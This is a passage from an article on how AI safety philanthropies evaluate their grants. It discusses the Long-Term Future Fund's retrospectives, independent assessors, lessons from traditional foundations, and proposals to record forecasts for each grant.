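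The reviews did not systematically check whether any project had done harm. This is a serious gap in AI safety, where a grant can speed up capabilities or help a company that later behaves recklessly. One commenter on Coefficient's 2026 hiring post said its earlier grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight and asked for a public account of what went wrong.

The Long-Term Future Fund later commissioned more retrospective evaluations but was unhappy with the results. Its lead said he hoped to make finding a better method a priority. The fund closed in 2026. Its *Closing the LTFF* says the managers will distribute up to three quarters of the remaining balance, mainly through the first Lightcone Commons round.

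The fund's 820 grants would still be worth studying. An evaluator could estimate the share that went well to within about 10 percentage points by spending five hours on each of 100 randomly chosen grants. At $100 an hour, this would cost $50,000, about 0.14% of what the fund gave away. The evaluator could reduce the cost by sending each grantee their original application with a few questions about what happened, then auditing a random sample of the answers.

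EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on the Transformative AI Fund that include an assessment of impact, with the first due before the end of 2026. Three months is too short to judge most research, so the early reports will probably be more informative about speed and spending than about impact. They would be much more useful if EA Funds also published its forecasts and reassessed the same grants after two or three years.

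Few outside assessors examine AI safety funders. Giving What We Can approached eight possible subjects for evaluation in 2026 but completed fewer evaluations than it wanted to, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. It won't apply its old assessment of the Long-Term Future Fund to that fund's successor, because the team and scope have changed. An assessor may also be less independent than it appears. Giving What We Can had initiated another fund that it evaluated, Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, and had written its publicity.

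### Learning from established foundations

Some critics think AI safety funders are reinventing methods that established foundations worked out long ago. One critic spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties before leading an AI policy group. He looked up the staff of five major AI safety funders and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation.

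In the homelessness competitions, applicants knew how the judges would score them. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. When the critic ran the AI group, he didn't know in similar detail what funders expected from it, such as how many bills it should have helped to edit for $2 million or how often its staff should have met congressional officials. He said he might have turned down the money or changed the group's plans if he had known.

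This is a good argument for telling grantees what a funder expects, but a weaker one for copying the points system. An apartment houses someone whether or not the programme earned points for it, but a meeting with an official may achieve nothing, so a policy group that earned points for meetings would soon hold too many. Habryka wants to give evaluators on his platform more freedom, and he dislikes the rubric SFF uses to help evaluators improve their notes.

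The argument for informal methods is that speed and expertise matter more than procedure. A funder with a six-month application cycle could miss the chance to start an organisation while its founders are available, and a professional grantmaker who knows little about AI might not recognise a good alignment proposal. Coefficient says its staff have learned from watching hundreds of AI grants since 2015, often with access to private information about the results.

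The critic doubts that AI governance grantmakers learn much from experience, because they rarely find out which grants reduced the risk. A malaria funder, by contrast, can see whether infections fell where it paid for nets. Hazell thinks AI safety grantmaking has a strong record, but he admits that many of the best examples are too sensitive to publish. Outsiders therefore can't check how much grantmakers have learned, which is a reason for grantmakers to record forecasts that a trusted assessor could score in private.

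Better procedures don't have to be slow. Even the critic would let a grantmaker override the points by explaining why they were misleading. Before each payment, a funder could ask for one page with the main reasons for the grant, three or four forecasts, and the result that would make the funder stop funding the work. If this took an hour per grant, Coefficient's two main AI safety funds would have needed 226 hours for all their public grants in 2025, or about six weeks of one person's time.
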